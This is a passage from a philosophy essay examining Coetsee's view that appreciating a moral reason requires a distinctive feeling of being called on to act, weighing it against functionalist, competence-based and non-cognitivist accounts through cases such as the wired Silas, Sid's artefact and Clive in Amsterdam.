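To get this result, Coetsee has to assume something about what feelings do. Suppose that indignation helps cause Juliet to confront Tybalt. In Silas, either the wiring plays that causal role directly or the feeling of unseemliness does. If the wiring does, the chain of causes inside him differs from the one inside her, and the account is about internal causes as well as outward behaviour. If the feeling does, it must have all the effects of indignation and none of its own. Coetsee could avoid both options by denying that indignation helps cause Juliet's action. But it would then be surprising if a feeling with no such effect made the difference between appreciating a reason and being blind to it.

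Coetsee thinks such feelings have effects. Comparing the experiences of moral, aesthetic and practical reasons, she says that differences in how they feel would, if anything, produce differences in what people are disposed to do. She also describes a man who persuades himself that he needn't give food to a beggar but still feels that he must. He experiences a clash, like someone who knows that two lines are the same length while one looks longer. A man who merely judges that it is bad to be itchy, and itches anyway, has no such clash. Coetsee takes this as evidence that the feeling of being called on to act represents something and the itch doesn't. But the clash is an effect of the feeling, so if Silas is a true duplicate, he experiences it too when he talks himself out of helping. By the same evidence, his feeling also represents something.

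She can answer that feelings guide behaviour in ordinary people and that she needs only one possible person in whom they don't. Some research suggests that motivation and feeling are less closely tied than one might expect. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, addicts can badly want a drug that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that rats without a working dopamine reward system still enjoy tastes. But these addicts and rats don't behave normally. Rats engineered to lack dopamine starve unless someone feeds them artificially or stimulates them with caffeine. So wanting and pleasure can occur separately, but it doesn't follow that one feeling could replace another without changing anything else.

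### What the duplicate lacks

Some philosophers would say that the wired Silas is impossible, because a feeling is just a state with certain causes and effects. Anyone with all of Juliet's dispositions would then have her feelings. Some have doubted that even pleasure, which looks like the clearest example of a feeling, has to be felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gilbert Ryle denied that pleasure is ever an episode of conscious experience, and that Fred Feldman takes it to be an attitude to which feeling is inessential. If titillation is a kind of pleasure and Feldman is right, Silas can't be titillated while having all of Juliet's attitudes.

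Coetsee acknowledges that some people understand feelings in functional terms, but replies that functional theories of representation usually try to do without feelings. That is true, and a defender of the functional-role account who says that feelings are functional takes on a controversial theory of consciousness that Block, for one, rejects. If feelings are functional, Coetsee would lose her argument against the functional-role account but could keep her own account, because appreciating a reason may still require the feeling of being called on to act, as one part of the role.

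A functionalist can instead accept that the feelings differ and reject step 4. In the puzzle about the two people looking at tomatoes, a person's use of the word "red" seems to leave out how red things look to her, but this gives us no reason to think that either person is wrong about tomatoes or secretly believes that they are green. By analogy, Silas and Juliet might both represent Benvolio's pain as a moral reason while it feels different to each of them. Block himself thinks that a thought's role can settle what it means without settling how it feels. Coetsee needs some reason to treat moral reasons differently from tomatoes, but when she introduces the argument she simply submits that a state with the right dispositions and the wrong feel would intuitively fail to be appreciation.

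That intuition may owe something to her choice of feelings. A man whom an injury excites sounds like a voyeur, who would want the fight to go on. The wired Silas wants it to stop, because Coetsee has given him Juliet's dispositions. Suppose that he instead hears something like a low hum whenever Juliet would feel called on to help, and that it leads him to think and act just as she does. It is much less obvious that he fails to appreciate anything. (Someone with no feelings at all would be a different case.)

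Titillation also has its own effects. People tend to seek out what titillates them, linger over it, and daydream about it afterwards. If helping the injured titillated Silas, we would expect him to hang around brawls hoping for casualties, and perhaps to start brawls himself. *Pleasure and Desire* describes the view of some philosophers that pleasure is a component of experience that is attractive in itself. If they are right, adding pleasure to a disposition always adds a motive. Coetsee might borrow Block's remark about happy thoughts and the immune system, and reply that these extra effects have nothing to do with what Silas's thought means. But hoping for casualties, unlike having a strong immune system, affects what Silas wants and plans, which Harman counts as part of the role. If Coetsee removes these effects as well, it becomes hard to say what makes the remaining feeling titillation.

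A further difficulty is that if Silas shares all of Juliet's dispositions, he too says that he is just a softie who can't bear seeing people in pain, and he means it. If a friend helped Juliet find better words, she might say that the pain seemed to call for someone to step in, and with the same help Silas would say so too. If asked whether helping people excites him, he would sincerely deny it. So either he is always wrong about his own experience, in a way nobody could ever discover, or he can tell what he feels. If he can tell, he will probably be embarrassed by it and wonder about his motives, and his mental life will no longer match Juliet's.

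Most people who knew this Silas would give him credit. He sits with Benvolio at night, takes no interest in remedies that would spare only himself, and tries to make amends when he has been unkind. Calling him a psychopath doesn't settle whether he is blind to moral reasons, since the dispute is about whether anyone with all of Juliet's dispositions could be. Still, the intuition that he is blind to them has some value. If Benvolio learned that every kindness from Silas had come with a private thrill, he might feel that something had been wrong between them all along. That suggests that feelings matter to friendship, but it isn't clear that they matter in the same way to whether Silas had appreciated the pain as a reason.

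### Responding to reasons as a competence

Susanne Mantel's account ties together dispositions that can otherwise look like unrelated habits, although it is an account of acting for a normative reason, not of appreciating one. In *Acting for reasons*, Mantel (2013) starts from Ernest Sosa's view that knowledge is "apt" belief, roughly a belief that is true because the believer is competent. Likewise, she argues, people act for a normative reason when they do what the reason supports because they are competent at doing what such reasons support. Her example in *Three cheers for dispositions* is Jill, who calls a doctor because Kate is injured.

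Mantel, in *Normative Competence Account*, explains that the competence has three parts. Jill is disposed to notice facts like Kate's injury, to be motivated by them to do what they favour, and then to do it. Errol Lord defends a related view, on which acting for a reason involves knowing how to use it as the reason it is.

Claire Field (2019), reviewing *Determined by Reasons*, Mantel's book on the subject, retells two cases that show why the middle part matters. In the first, an earthquake has buried Bob under his house, and only a scream can save him. Knowing this, he wonders whether his life is worth saving, remembers a failed job interview, and gets so angry that he screams. His belief about the danger causes the right act, but only through his anger about something unrelated. In the second, Anna gives Bill a present because it is his birthday. She wants to borrow money for a bicycle,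 and Bill is generous only on his birthday to people who bring presents. Unlike Bob, Anna acts on the right fact, but she treats it as an opportunity. Field says she is unresponsive to its force as a reason.

The itchy Silas is much like Anna. Benvolio's pain leads him to do the right thing, but only because doing it will get him something else. Mantel can therefore exclude Benvolio without requiring any particular feelings. She can also include Juliet, because she allows that people may act for normative reasons out of inclination, without thinking of them as reasons. This makes her account a stronger rival to Coetsee's than a simple list of causes and effects would be.

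The wired Silas, however, seems to have all three parts of the competence. Coetsee calls her psychopaths lucky, and one might object that Silas does the right thing only because someone happened to wire him well. But Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Determined by Reasons* observes that we all have our dispositions largely by accident. Juliet did not choose her temperament or her upbringing. If her good luck doesn't stop her from responding to reasons, Silas's shouldn't stop him, and Coetsee again has to rely on how his state feels.

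The account would need changes before it could explain appreciation in Coetsee's sense. For Mantel, normative reasons are facts, and nobody is competent at responding to reasons that don't exist. Field suggests that someone could still exercise the competence on misleading evidence, which would cover Juliet if Benvolio were faking. It wouldn't cover Tybalt, whose error about insults is systematic. To include him, a defender would have to drop the success requirement and keep only the dispositions, which would make the account a better-organised functional-role account.

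Another objection in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review is that the competence is too close to what it is supposed to explain. Knowing that Jill is good at responding to injuries does little to explain why she called the doctor. Both reviews also raise the question of whether a person needs a standing disposition at all. Field imagines someone who walks past the same homeless man every day and never thinks of giving him money. One evening the sad look in the homeless man's eyes makes the passerby see how callous he has been, and he gives the man something. Mantel answers that in such cases other dispositions had been suppressing the relevant one. But as Field says, if the passerby had that disposition all along, it is hard to see what he learned that evening.

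A functionalist can reply that the passer-by acquired the disposition on the spot and might lose it by morning. That seems possible, but it is a stretch to call something so brief a competence. The reply also doesn't account for someone who responds to a reason once and was never, even for that minute, disposed to respond to another like it. Coetsee can say more simply that the man's need struck the passer-by as calling for help. This could happen just once, whatever the passer-by was disposed to do the next day.

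## What does the feeling of being called on to act add?

When the passer-by saw the look in the homeless man's eyes, the man's need struck him as calling for help. Coetsee thinks that Silas never has this kind of experience. He does what Juliet does, but only after Benvolio's pain makes him feel preoccupied, itchy or weirded out. Coetsee's own condition is that an agent implicitly appreciates a consideration as a moral reason to do something only if, at least in paradigmatic and non-derivative cases, her representation of it is "associated with phenomenal feel qM", where qM is whatever feeling is typical of appreciating moral reasons.

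She takes the idea from philosophers of mind who hold that how a mental state feels determines what it represents, but she doesn't commit herself to this as a general theory. Her "only if" means that the feeling is necessary, and she allows that an agent may also need to track moral reasons and have a state with the right role.

She weakens the condition in two further ways. The feeling may be basic or a "cocktail" of other feelings, such as bodily sensations and emotions. The feeling also need not return every time. Someone who has seen red can later think about red things without picturing them, much as "she" can refer to a woman named in an earlier sentence. So a nurse who once felt that a patient's pain called for help may fetch the morphine twenty years later without feeling anything.

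Coetsee needs this last allowance, because people keep promises on days when they feel flat. But if the nurse's present state no longer feels like anything, something else must make it the same kind of state as the earlier one, presumably her memory or the role it still plays in her thinking. Suppose a colleague learned the job by copying her and now thinks and acts just as she does, but has never had the feeling. On Coetsee's account, only the nurse appreciates her patients' pain as a moral reason, because of an experience she may have forgotten. History can matter in this way, as it does with the word "she", but a single forgotten experience seems a weak basis for distinguishing the nurse from her colleague.

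### From the supermarket to the piano

Coetsee's first example of the feeling is set in a supermarket. Your favourite steak is on sale next to some tofu, for which you have no appetite. But you have recently learned how cruelly the meat industry treats animals, and when you think of this you feel compelled to take the tofu. Coetsee describes a force that lends weight to buying it "in a particular authoritative way" and that seems to come from the cruelty, since it can't come from your appetite. We can call this feeling "felt direction". It may be gentle, as when you remember that your elderly neighbour is lonely and loves baseball, and this seems to favour taking her to a game, though you don't feel that you must. It may be stronger, as when you see a man harassing someone in the street and feel that you have to step in.

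Chappell's *How Encounters with Values Generate Moral Demandingness* describes something similar, using G. K. Chesterton's story of the young Francis of Assisi. Francis is selling velvet to a merchant when a beggar interrupts them. By the time Francis finishes with the merchant, the beggar has gone, so he abandons his stall, runs through the streets until he finds the beggar, and loads him with money. As Chappell sees it, the beggar confronts Francis with a demand that he didn't create and that has no place in his plans. She admits that describing an experience can't by itself refute a rival theory. The description can only be sincere, accurate and significant, and readers have to check its accuracy against their own lives. Some may find that in the supermarket they have only a thought about animals, followed by a decision.

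The shopper also believes explicitly that the cruelty is a moral reason. To show that Juliet could have the feeling without the belief, Coetsee describes a series of experiences of what may or must happen. You can see that a log teetering on the edge of a cliff might fall, and then that it is definitely about to. A small child with no idea of a law of nature can see this too. Other experiences concern what we can do. Psychologists who follow J. J. Gibson say that a chair "affords" sitting, meaning that people see it as something to sit on. Someone who would like some air may see a door as something that may well be opened, and a claustrophobic child may see it as something that must be opened.

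The last group concerns what there is reason to do. You come to a fork in a wood and notice a shady spot down one path. The shade seems relevant for a moment, but you decide you have no reason to sit down, and nothing draws you down either path. At the other extreme, when you see the harassment in the street, stepping in feels required. The child at the door also feels that he must act, but he feels driven to, whereas you feel that you ought to.

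The examples of the log and the door make it plausible that people can experience a "must" without having the concept, but they help less with "ought". A child can learn what logs do by watching them fall, but he can't learn in the same way that somebody was required to step in. Coetsee's best example of experiencing an "ought" without the concept is Jasmine, a young jazz pianist who knows no theory and has no idea of an "aesthetic reason". When she hears the band play a G-seventh chord in a particular way, it seems to direct her to ease into a C-major-seventh chord in a certain way.

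Feeling that the music needs a chord is different from expecting it. Jasmine may expect the C chord because jazz musicians play that progression constantly and she must have heard it thousands of times. But a good player can expect the usual chord and feel that the music needs a different one, or hear the usual chord and wince at how it was played. So it's believable that Jasmine hears one chord as a reason for another without being able to say so, and that Juliet could take Benvolio's pain as a reason in the same way.

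### Being pushed and being called on

In another version of Silas's story, Benvolio is in hospital, and whenever Silas thinks of Benvolio's pain, he has a sudden desire to send a get-well card. He could resist the desire, but he finds it inexplicable, as we would if a high-pitched sound made us want to jump up and down. He feels that the pain causes the desire, but sending a card doesn't seem to him to make sense in light of the pain, as it would to Juliet if she sent one.

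That difference would also show in what the cousins do. If they heard that Benvolio finds get-well cards depressing, Juliet would visit him instead, while Silas would presumably still want to send a card. A functionalist can say that "making sense" is just this flexibility. But Silas can tell that the urge makes no sense to him just from having it, without waiting to see what he would do about cards. This is the best reason to think Coetsee has noticed something that a list of dispositions leaves out.

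*Experiencing Mandates* (Mitchell 2021) discusses a range of experiences of being called on to act, most of which have nothing to do with morality. Everything on a dessert trolley looks edible, some of the desserts look inviting, and the chocolate éclairs "simply must be eaten". A recruit hears his drill instructor's orders as having authority over him, while the parent of a petulant child hears a demand for a toy and feels no pull at all. Susanna Siegel had explained such experiences by how the object appears to someone, both as something to be acted on and as something they are already answering to. Mitchell objects that a football fan can see that a striker has to kick the ball, and see the striker responding to this, without feeling answerable himself.

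Mitchell traces the sense of authority to bodily feelings. Music can seem to invite dancing, but he doubts that it can look or sound as if it has authority over anyone. When music "commands" us to dance, we feel our muscles getting ready without having decided to dance, and we describe this as obeying.

If this were also true of Juliet, the authority she finds in Benvolio's pain would be her own body preparing to intervene. That would be awkward for Coetsee, because Silas's problem is supposed to be that he is driven. But Mitchell is writing about perception and bodily action, and his explanation doesn't easily extend to moral demands. A man on a diet may feel his hand moving towards the éclair without feeling required to eat it. People can also feel the force of a demand when there is no action left to prepare for, as when someone realises that he should have written to a friend who has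 since died. Coetsee's complaint that Siegel doesn't distinguish being driven from being required seems fair. But she describes being required in legal terms, as coming under the "jurisdiction" of a "governing authority", and doesn't say much about how it feels.

Huck is a hard case for that description. Coetsee suggests that he has a visceral impression of something like Jim's equal moral personhood, which calls out to him "in a governing way". But in the novel, Huck feels governed by Providence, which he thinks is watching him and wants him to turn Jim in. He feels wicked when he chooses Jim. Huck is clearly moved by the memory of Jim standing his watch for him, but nothing in the passage suggests that he thinks it has authority over him. Either felt direction can be much less forceful than Coetsee's language implies, or Huck is moved by affection instead.

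### Which attitudes are the moral ones?

Coetsee also offers her account to non-cognitivists, who have to say which favourable and unfavourable attitudes are the moral ones. Björnsson and McPherson, in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, give the example of a sports fan who boos her own team for playing badly. The fan disapproves of the players, but she needn't disagree with someone who thinks they did nothing morally wrong.

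David Merli argues that any answer will be either too narrow or too broad. Allan Gibbard, for example, suggests that to think an act wrong is, roughly, to plan to resent anyone who does it and to feel guilty if one does it oneself. This excludes the fan's booing. But people in a society like ours might respond to wrongdoing with contempt and shame instead. We would still see our disputes with them as disagreements about what is wrong, so Gibbard's answer is too narrow. We might say instead that people who think an act wrong plan to punish it in some way, but another society might only try to prevent wrongdoing. If any kind of disdain is enough, the answer is too broad, because it includes the fan's booing again.

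Coetsee proposes that non-cognitivists identify the moral attitudes partly by how they feel. The attitude must present Benvolio's pain as calling for the card, and with the kind of authority typical of moral reasons. This excludes both the fan and Silas's compulsion. It also handles the society that feels contempt and shame better than Gibbard's answer does, because people in that society could feel the same authority as we do and then react with different emotions. Coetsee denies that felt direction has to be an emotion, partly because she wants to allow for a Spock-like Kantian who has no emotions but still feels the force of a demand.

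However, Merli's method can also be used to test Coetsee's proposal. Members of another society might argue about lying, blame liars, and try not to lie, yet experience moral demands quite differently from us. If we would still say that they disagree with us about lying, then no particular feeling makes an attitude moral. Coetsee can allow for a wider range of feelings, as her talk of a cocktail suggests, but she then has to say what unites them. If their role in people's lives unites them, her proposal relies on the functional-role account after all.

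Björnsson and McPherson offer a functional solution of their own. In the clearest cases, they say, someone who judges an act wrong:

- is averse to it;
- accepts the judgment, as opposed to merely having the impression that the act is wrong;
- is ready to argue with people who disagree;
- bases the judgment on harm, or on a failure to respect boundaries that sustain cooperation;
- is disposed to be hostile to the wrongdoer, perhaps only by withholding small kindnesses.

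These features tend to reinforce one another, and we still recognise a moral judgment when some of them are missing. No special feeling is on the list, so if this account works, non-cognitivists don't need Coetsee's help with moral judgments. But the second item excludes Juliet. Stopping Tybalt may seem right to her, but she doesn't accept a judgment that it is right, and she wouldn't argue for one. Coetsee is trying to explain what happens in someone who hasn't yet accepted such a judgment. Non-cognitivists also have their own reasons to be interested in felt authority. *Gripped by authority* (2018), which defends a version of non-cognitivism, lists the authority of moral reasons among the serious challenges to that view.

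### From a call to a desire

Cognitivists, who think that moral judgments are beliefs, have to explain why these beliefs so often motivate people. Coetsee answers that Juliet feels called on to act by Benvolio's pain, and that she accepts this call by wanting to help. Her desire comes directly from his pain rather than from a general wish to be moral, so Smith can't accuse her of fetishism. She could also have rejected the call. Coetsee imagines an evil demon who feels the same call but always dismisses it and has no desire to help.

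Coetsee compares this with the Stoic view that people are moved when they assent to certain impressions. *How Emotions Grasp Value* (Kauppinen 2024) develops the same idea in more detail. Even a Stoic sage turns pale when a building collapses nearby, but he then refuses to agree that there is anything to fear. According to Kauppinen, a feeling makes an action seem called for, and a person who doesn't reject that impression will normally be motivated to act and will believe that there is a reason to. This explains why feelings usually, but not always, move us. If you read about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti and become angry, you still feel that something should be done to the enslavers, though you can do nothing and aren't even tempted to try.

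Kauppinen, though, thinks the feeling directs us rather than describing anything. Fear of an escaped gorilla, for example, directs you to get away and to treat the gorilla's strength as a reason for doing so. Such a direction can't be false, though it can be a bad one. This makes the link with action easy to understand, but cognitivists want moral thoughts to describe how things are. Coetsee says that they can understand a felt demand as a description, but she then needs to explain why this description moves people when most descriptions don't. She says that a solicitation naturally solicits a response. That is true, but people can also ignore a solicitation, such as a ringing phone.

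### What a clash shows

Everything so far assumes that the feeling is about something. Coetsee's evidence is that the man who talks himself out of feeding the beggar feels a clash, as with a visual illusion, while an itch produces none. But the clash is itself an effect of the feeling, and Mitchell explains how it might arise. When you resist the éclair, you feel the strain of holding back an action your body has begun to prepare for. Such a clash requires only one process that prepares the body to act and another that stops it. This can't fully explain the beggar case, because the man may still feel uneasy an hour later on the train, when there is nobody to feed.

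The comparison with the itch is unfair in any case. The man who judges that he needn't give rejects what he feels called on to do, but someone who judges that it is bad to itch isn't rejecting the urge to scratch. A fairer comparison is with a boy who has chickenpox and is convinced that he mustn't scratch. He still feels the urge, so he feels torn. Some philosophers think that unpleasant feelings have a kind of content. Kauppinen cites Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, who compare it to the command "Less of me!" If they are right, even an itch has content, though it is about the itch and not about anybody's need.

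Coetsee accepts in a footnote that if you feel compelled to do something but judge it unnecessary, you experience a dissonance that you wouldn't get from nausea. So the claustrophobe who knows that he can stay in the room is torn too. A clash with judgment therefore shows at most that a feeling has content. It can't show that the feeling presents a reason rather than merely compelling you to act, which is the difference Coetsee needs between Juliet and Silas.

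Philosophers also disagree about the comparison with visual illusions. They call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists against the person's own judgment, as when someone fears a spider that she knows is harmless. Tappolet (2012), in *Emotions, Perceptions, and Emotional Illusions*, argues that these emotions are a kind of perceptual illusion, which would support Coetsee. *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (2013) rejects the comparison as misleading and likens recalcitrant emotions to weakness of will, in which people respond to reasons, but to inferior ones. Emotions do differ from sight, since we can sensibly ask someone why she is afraid, but it would be odd to ask for her reasons for seeing one line as longer. The man who refuses the beggar could also be described as responding to a reason, the beggar's hunger, that in his official opinion doesn't count for much.

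### Part of appreciation, or its effect?

If the feeling is a response to a reason, it might come after appreciation. Perhaps Juliet first takes in that Benvolio's pain matters and then feels called on to act, much as people blush because they are embarrassed. Silas's lack of the feeling would still be good evidence that he doesn't appreciate the reason, but his blindness wouldn't consist in that lack. Coetsee's examples are all compatible with this. Dings, in *Understanding phenomenological differences in how affordances solicit action*, argues that whether something solicits an action depends on what the agent is concerned about, and how the solicitation feels depends on the character of that concern. On this view, the door feels as it does to the claustrophobe because he is desperate to get out, and the pain feels as it does to Juliet because she cares about Benvolio. Arpaly could agree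 and say that the caring is what matters.

Kauppinen considers a similar objection to his own examples, one of which comes from *Les Misérables*. Jean, a former convict, steals an orphan's only coin, knowing that it is wrong. That night he lies awake weeping with guilt, and sees the wrongness of what he did more clearly than ever before. Kauppinen compares him to a scientist who has read everything about colour in a black-and-white room and then sees a ripe tomato. The objection is that Jean might first have grasped the wrongness without any emotion, and that grasping it then caused his guilt. Kauppinen replies that values call for responses, so no one could fully grasp what it is for something to have value through a neutral state of mind. He adds that he can't think of any state other than a feeling that could make this possible.

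This is a good argument that Jean's guilt is part of *fully* grasping what he did. But Coetsee defines appreciation as what matters for moral agency, and most readers blame Jean for taking the coin, even though he felt nothing at the time, because he knew it was wrong. That knowledge seems to have been enough to make him a moral agent. Coetsee can reply that Jean must have had such feelings before prison hardened him, and that his knowledge derives from them. But she can say the same about anyone who acts well, or deserves blame, without feeling anything at the time, so only someone who had never had the feeling could be a counterexample. Such people are hard to find, and it is even harder to know how to interpret their cases.

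### Whom the account might let in

Coetsee suggests that her account could help us understand "marginal" moral agents, who may appreciate moral reasons only implicitly. Adding a necessary condition can't make anyone qualify who didn't before. But if the feeling of being called on to act replaces the requirement to give explanations, people no longer fail just because they can't explain themselves.

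Coetsee mentions victims of what Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, people whose society has denied them the concepts they need to make sense of their own experience. Before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed, a secretary whose boss kept touching her might have felt strongly that somebody should stop him, but told her friends that she was probably being oversensitive, much as Juliet calls herself a softie. On Coetsee's account, the secretary may already have appreciated a moral reason that she couldn't name. Ebels-Duggan (2017), in *Beyond Words*, argues that we can fully appreciate some values only through experience, and that we then can't fully communicate our reasons for caring about them. That may be part of why her friends didn't see the problem, but the secretary also lacked words that other people later found. Her feeling doesn't prove her right, since Tybalt may feel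 just as strongly that an insult calls for a beating.

Coetsee also mentions people with cognitive disabilities. A man with a severe intellectual disability might see another resident of his care home crying and bring over his own blanket, without being able to say why. On the discursive account he doesn't appreciate the moral reason to help, though on Coetsee's he might. But because he can't describe what he feels, his carers have to go by the same behaviour a functionalist would look for, such as whether he tries something else when the blanket doesn't help and whether he relaxes when the crying stops.

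It is even harder to tell whether animals feel called on to act. A dog may press against a crying child, and if a toddler can see a door as something that must be opened, perhaps the dog can feel that the crying calls for something. Kauppinen suspects that animal emotions may direct an animal to act without directing it to treat anything as a reason, because only creatures that can ask themselves whether to act have a use for treating things as reasons. Mitchell warns against describing such experiences in ways that would require animals and infants to represent themselves, and a sense of being under an authority's jurisdiction seems at least as demanding. We also can't look for cases where the feeling clashes with the dog's better judgment if the dog has none. But whether or not it feels a demand, a dog that could get away from the noise and stays with the child is behaving more like Juliet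 than like the itchy Silas.

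## Is there a feeling peculiar to moral reasons?

Jasmine hears one chord as calling for another, and Juliet feels that Benvolio's pain calls for someone to step in. If the two experiences feel the same, Juliet's feeling shows at most that she takes the pain as a reason of some kind, not as a moral reason. Coetsee therefore looks for a difference between how moral and other reasons feel, and her main example is a man called Sid.

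### Sid and the artefact

Sid's religious parents own an artefact they regard as sacred. They believe morality requires them to keep it in a place of honour, on a pedestal in the living room. Sid learns to treat it exactly as they do, but only out of habit. Coetsee then describes three occasions, years apart, on which Sid collapses onto the sofa, notices that the artefact has fallen on the floor, and would much rather not get up.

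As a boy, he realises that his parents will scold him if they find the artefact there. He wants to avoid that, so he feels directed to put it back. Years later, home from art classes at college, he sees how the artefact would complete the look of the room and feels directed to complete it. As an adult, he converts to his parents' religion, feels the authority of the artefact's sacred status, and feels "solemnly directed" to return it to the place it deserves.

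Coetsee thinks that Sid's experience as a convert is new to him and that nothing he felt as a boy or a student could have taught him what it is like. It doesn't matter whether the artefact is sacred, since appreciation can be mistaken. She finds the example useful because we can easily imagine Sid's feelings changing while his other dispositions stay more or less the same.

They probably wouldn't stay the same for long. If his parents were away for a month, the boy would leave the artefact on the floor. The student might decide it looked better on the windowsill. The convert would put it back even in an empty house, and even on an ugly pedestal. So Sid's story doesn't isolate feeling from everything else.

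The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* (2021) describes the general method, which philosophers call a phenomenal contrast argument. Susanna Siegel, for example, compares how a forest looks before and after someone learns to recognise pine trees at a glance. The person gains a feeling of familiarity, and Siegel argues that the best explanation is that their visual experience now presents some of the trees as pines. The strength of such an argument depends on how well it rules out other explanations.

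Another explanation of Sid's case is that his thoughts differ. The boy is thinking about a scolding, the student about composition, and the convert about what is holy. Perhaps the feeling of being directed is the same each time. The same could be true of Coetsee's three people in a bar who keep their distance from a stranger, one because he fears her reaction, another because he is in awe of her beauty, and the third because he respects her dignity. Coetsee denies that there is one generic experience of reasons, but the view she has in mind pairs that experience with different dispositions, and she doesn't discuss different thoughts. This matters for Juliet because she has no explicit moral thought to accompany her feeling, so if the feeling of being directed is generic, something else must make hers moral.

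### Authority that doesn't depend on me

Coetsee doesn't think that moral reasons feel moral because they feel stronger than other reasons. A devoted artist may feel the demands of his art more vividly than those of morality. Moral reasons also don't have to seem to take priority. You may feel that your neighbour's loneliness is a reason to take her to a baseball game without feeling that it outweighs your errands or your wish to finish the music you are playing.

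What distinguishes moral reasons, she suggests, is that their authority feels independent of the person who feels it. She compares three cases:

- You have a reason to take your car to the mechanic today because you want to go for a long drive tomorrow. It feels as if you could get rid of this reason by giving up the drive.
- A piece of music seems to demand a certain final note. Giving up a plan won't remove this demand, but it feels as if you could have escaped it by having a very different ear, such as that of an accomplished Tuvan throat singer.
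- Your neighbour's loneliness seems to call for a visit. It doesn't feel as if you could have escaped this by having the sensibilities of a sophisticated Nazi.

Coetsee is describing how these reasons feel, and notes that moral reasons may not in fact depend on us any less than the others do. Even so, it is hard to see how you could feel that a reason would still bind you if you were a Nazi. That seems more like a conclusion you would draw from thinking about the feeling. A defender could reply that the conclusion makes explicit something already in the experience, much as we can feel that a wall is solid before we think about what would happen if we pushed it.

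The description also seems too broad. Take a man who has stopped caring about his health and finds a lump in his neck. He may feel that the lump is a reason to see a doctor, without feeling that his indifference excuses him from going. His reason is prudential, but its authority doesn't seem to him to depend on what he wants.

Juliet presents the opposite problem, because she calls herself a softie and so attributes the pull of Benvolio's pain to her own sensibility, as if a tougher girl would have had nothing to respond to. Coetsee can reply that Juliet misdescribes her experience, since Coetsee does say that people often don't attend closely enough to notice what is distinctive about such feelings. We might test this by asking Juliet whether Tybalt ought to stop even if nobody minded watching. But if she said yes, we would learn what she believes when asked, not how the pain felt to her.

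### Clive in the Lake District

In *Gripped by authority*, Horgan and Timmons describe felt authority more fully, using an example from Ian McEwan's novel *Amsterdam*. The composer Clive Linley is hiking when he thinks of the melody he needs to finish a symphony. Nearby, a man attacks a woman and drags her by the ankle while she screams. Clive sees that he must help her, but he hurries away because he is afraid of losing the melody. Afterwards he tells himself that he feels excitement, not shame. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that he does feel shame.

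Drawing on the philosophers Jean Hampton and J. L. Mackie, they list seven elements of such an experience. Applied to Clive, they are roughly these:

- **Pull:** the attack draws him towards judging that he must step in, and towards doing so.
- **Independence:** the pull doesn't seem to come from his desires or from any convention.
- **External source:** it seems to come from what is happening to the woman.
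- **Inescapable necessity:** the reason seems to apply to him whatever he does or thinks.
- **Grip:** it takes hold of him without his choosing, and to be in its grip is already to judge that he ought to help.
- **Compelling rightness:** he feels ordered to help, and the order seems right.
- **Motivation:** he has some motive to help, although his ambition wins.

Coetsee's felt independence covers the second and third elements, and perhaps the fourth. But Horgan and Timmons also hold that moral judgments typically seem to trump desire and convention, so that what Clive wants for his symphony doesn't seem to justify leaving. Coetsee doesn't require this. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the list concerns reasons that seem to *require* an act, and a reason can favor an act without seeming to require it. Hampton also says that a reason can have authority when other reasons outweigh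 it. The weaker requirement is clearly better for appreciation, because someone who has to break one promise to keep another can appreciate both promises as moral reasons.

Horgan and Timmons do disagree with Coetsee about motivation. They take the experience to be motivating in itself, while Coetsee allows that a demon could feel the call and have no desire to answer it.

Their discussion of Clive's other beliefs also bears on whether the feeling is peculiar to morality. Before Clive judges that he should help, he comes to believe that the woman is in danger. What he sees draws him to this belief from outside, against his wishes, and he can't help forming it. So evidence also has an authority that feels independent of us. Coetsee can reply that evidence calls for belief, whereas Benvolio's pain calls for action. That reply works for Clive's evidence but not for the man who finds the lump,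 since he feels called on to act.

### Does the feeling present a moral fact?

Horgan and Timmons don't think that Clive's experience commits anyone to moral facts. On their view, someone who believes that Bertie will apologise to Madeline is committed to the world's being a certain way. Someone who judges that Bertie ought to apologise has a different kind of commitment, an "ought-commitment", towards the same possibility. They think there is no further fact, *that Bertie ought to apologise*, for the judgment to describe. They argue that this view fits everything we can observe in our own experience. But they also think that introspection alone can't tell us whether the experience presents a moral fact, and they don't claim that it supports their view over its rivals.

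FitzPatrick argues in *Moral Phenomenology and the Value-Laden World* (2021) that this account leaves something out. Suppose you are walking between meetings when a careless driver knocks a child off her bicycle and speeds away. You feel you must go to her, and if someone asks why, you mention her plight, not your desires. Now suppose you have become fond of a café and committed yourself to its success, though no duty requires this. You hear that it can't pay this month's rent, and you feel you must donate. Here too you would mention the café's plight, not your desires.

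FitzPatrick thinks the difference lies in the standard behind the demand. You know you took up the café's cause because you happened to like it. But the standard that requires you to help the child seems to bind you whatever you have chosen and however your parents raised you, and to deserve your commitment.

Horgan and Timmons have part of an answer. They compare a moral failure with breaking a diet. The dieter may also feel guilty, as if she had defied an authority, but she feels that the diet has authority over her only because she chose it. They could say the same of the café, which explains why its demand feels optional. But FitzPatrick wants more than the absence of choice. A man raised with a strict code of honour never chose it either, and he might come to see it as merely something his family drilled into him, whereas the standard about the child doesn't seem like that.

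FitzPatrick says that this argument doesn't establish moral realism, the view that there are moral facts in the world, because a Kantian who bases morality on reason could also accept the argument. He argues separately that other kinds of moral experience do present moral facts. Coetsee can stay out of the dispute over realism, since she offers her account to philosophers on both sides. But she has some reason to hope that FitzPatrick's description of the feeling includes too much, because the more the feeling involves, the less likely Juliet is to have it. Juliet sees a man in pain, and nothing in her story suggests that she is aware of a standard behind what she feels.

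### One feeling or many?

Perhaps there is no single feeling to describe. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Is moral phenomenology unified?*, argues that moral judgments about harm, hierarchy, reciprocity and impurity have no common feel, and that even judgments about different relations to harm don't share one. A person might recoil from someone who spits on a grave, bristle at a friend who never pays his share, and feel a dull unease about a famine abroad. It isn't obvious that these experiences share anything beyond being somewhat unpleasant.

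A natural reply is that we experience every moral obligation as a demand, based on a sense of what is fitting. Sinnott-Armstrong answers that such suggestions are either too narrow to cover all moral obligations or too broad to capture anything peculiar to morality. Felt independence seems to have both faults. It is too broad if it includes the man with the lump, and too narrow if some people regard respect for their elders as a moral duty but feel it simply as the way their family does things.

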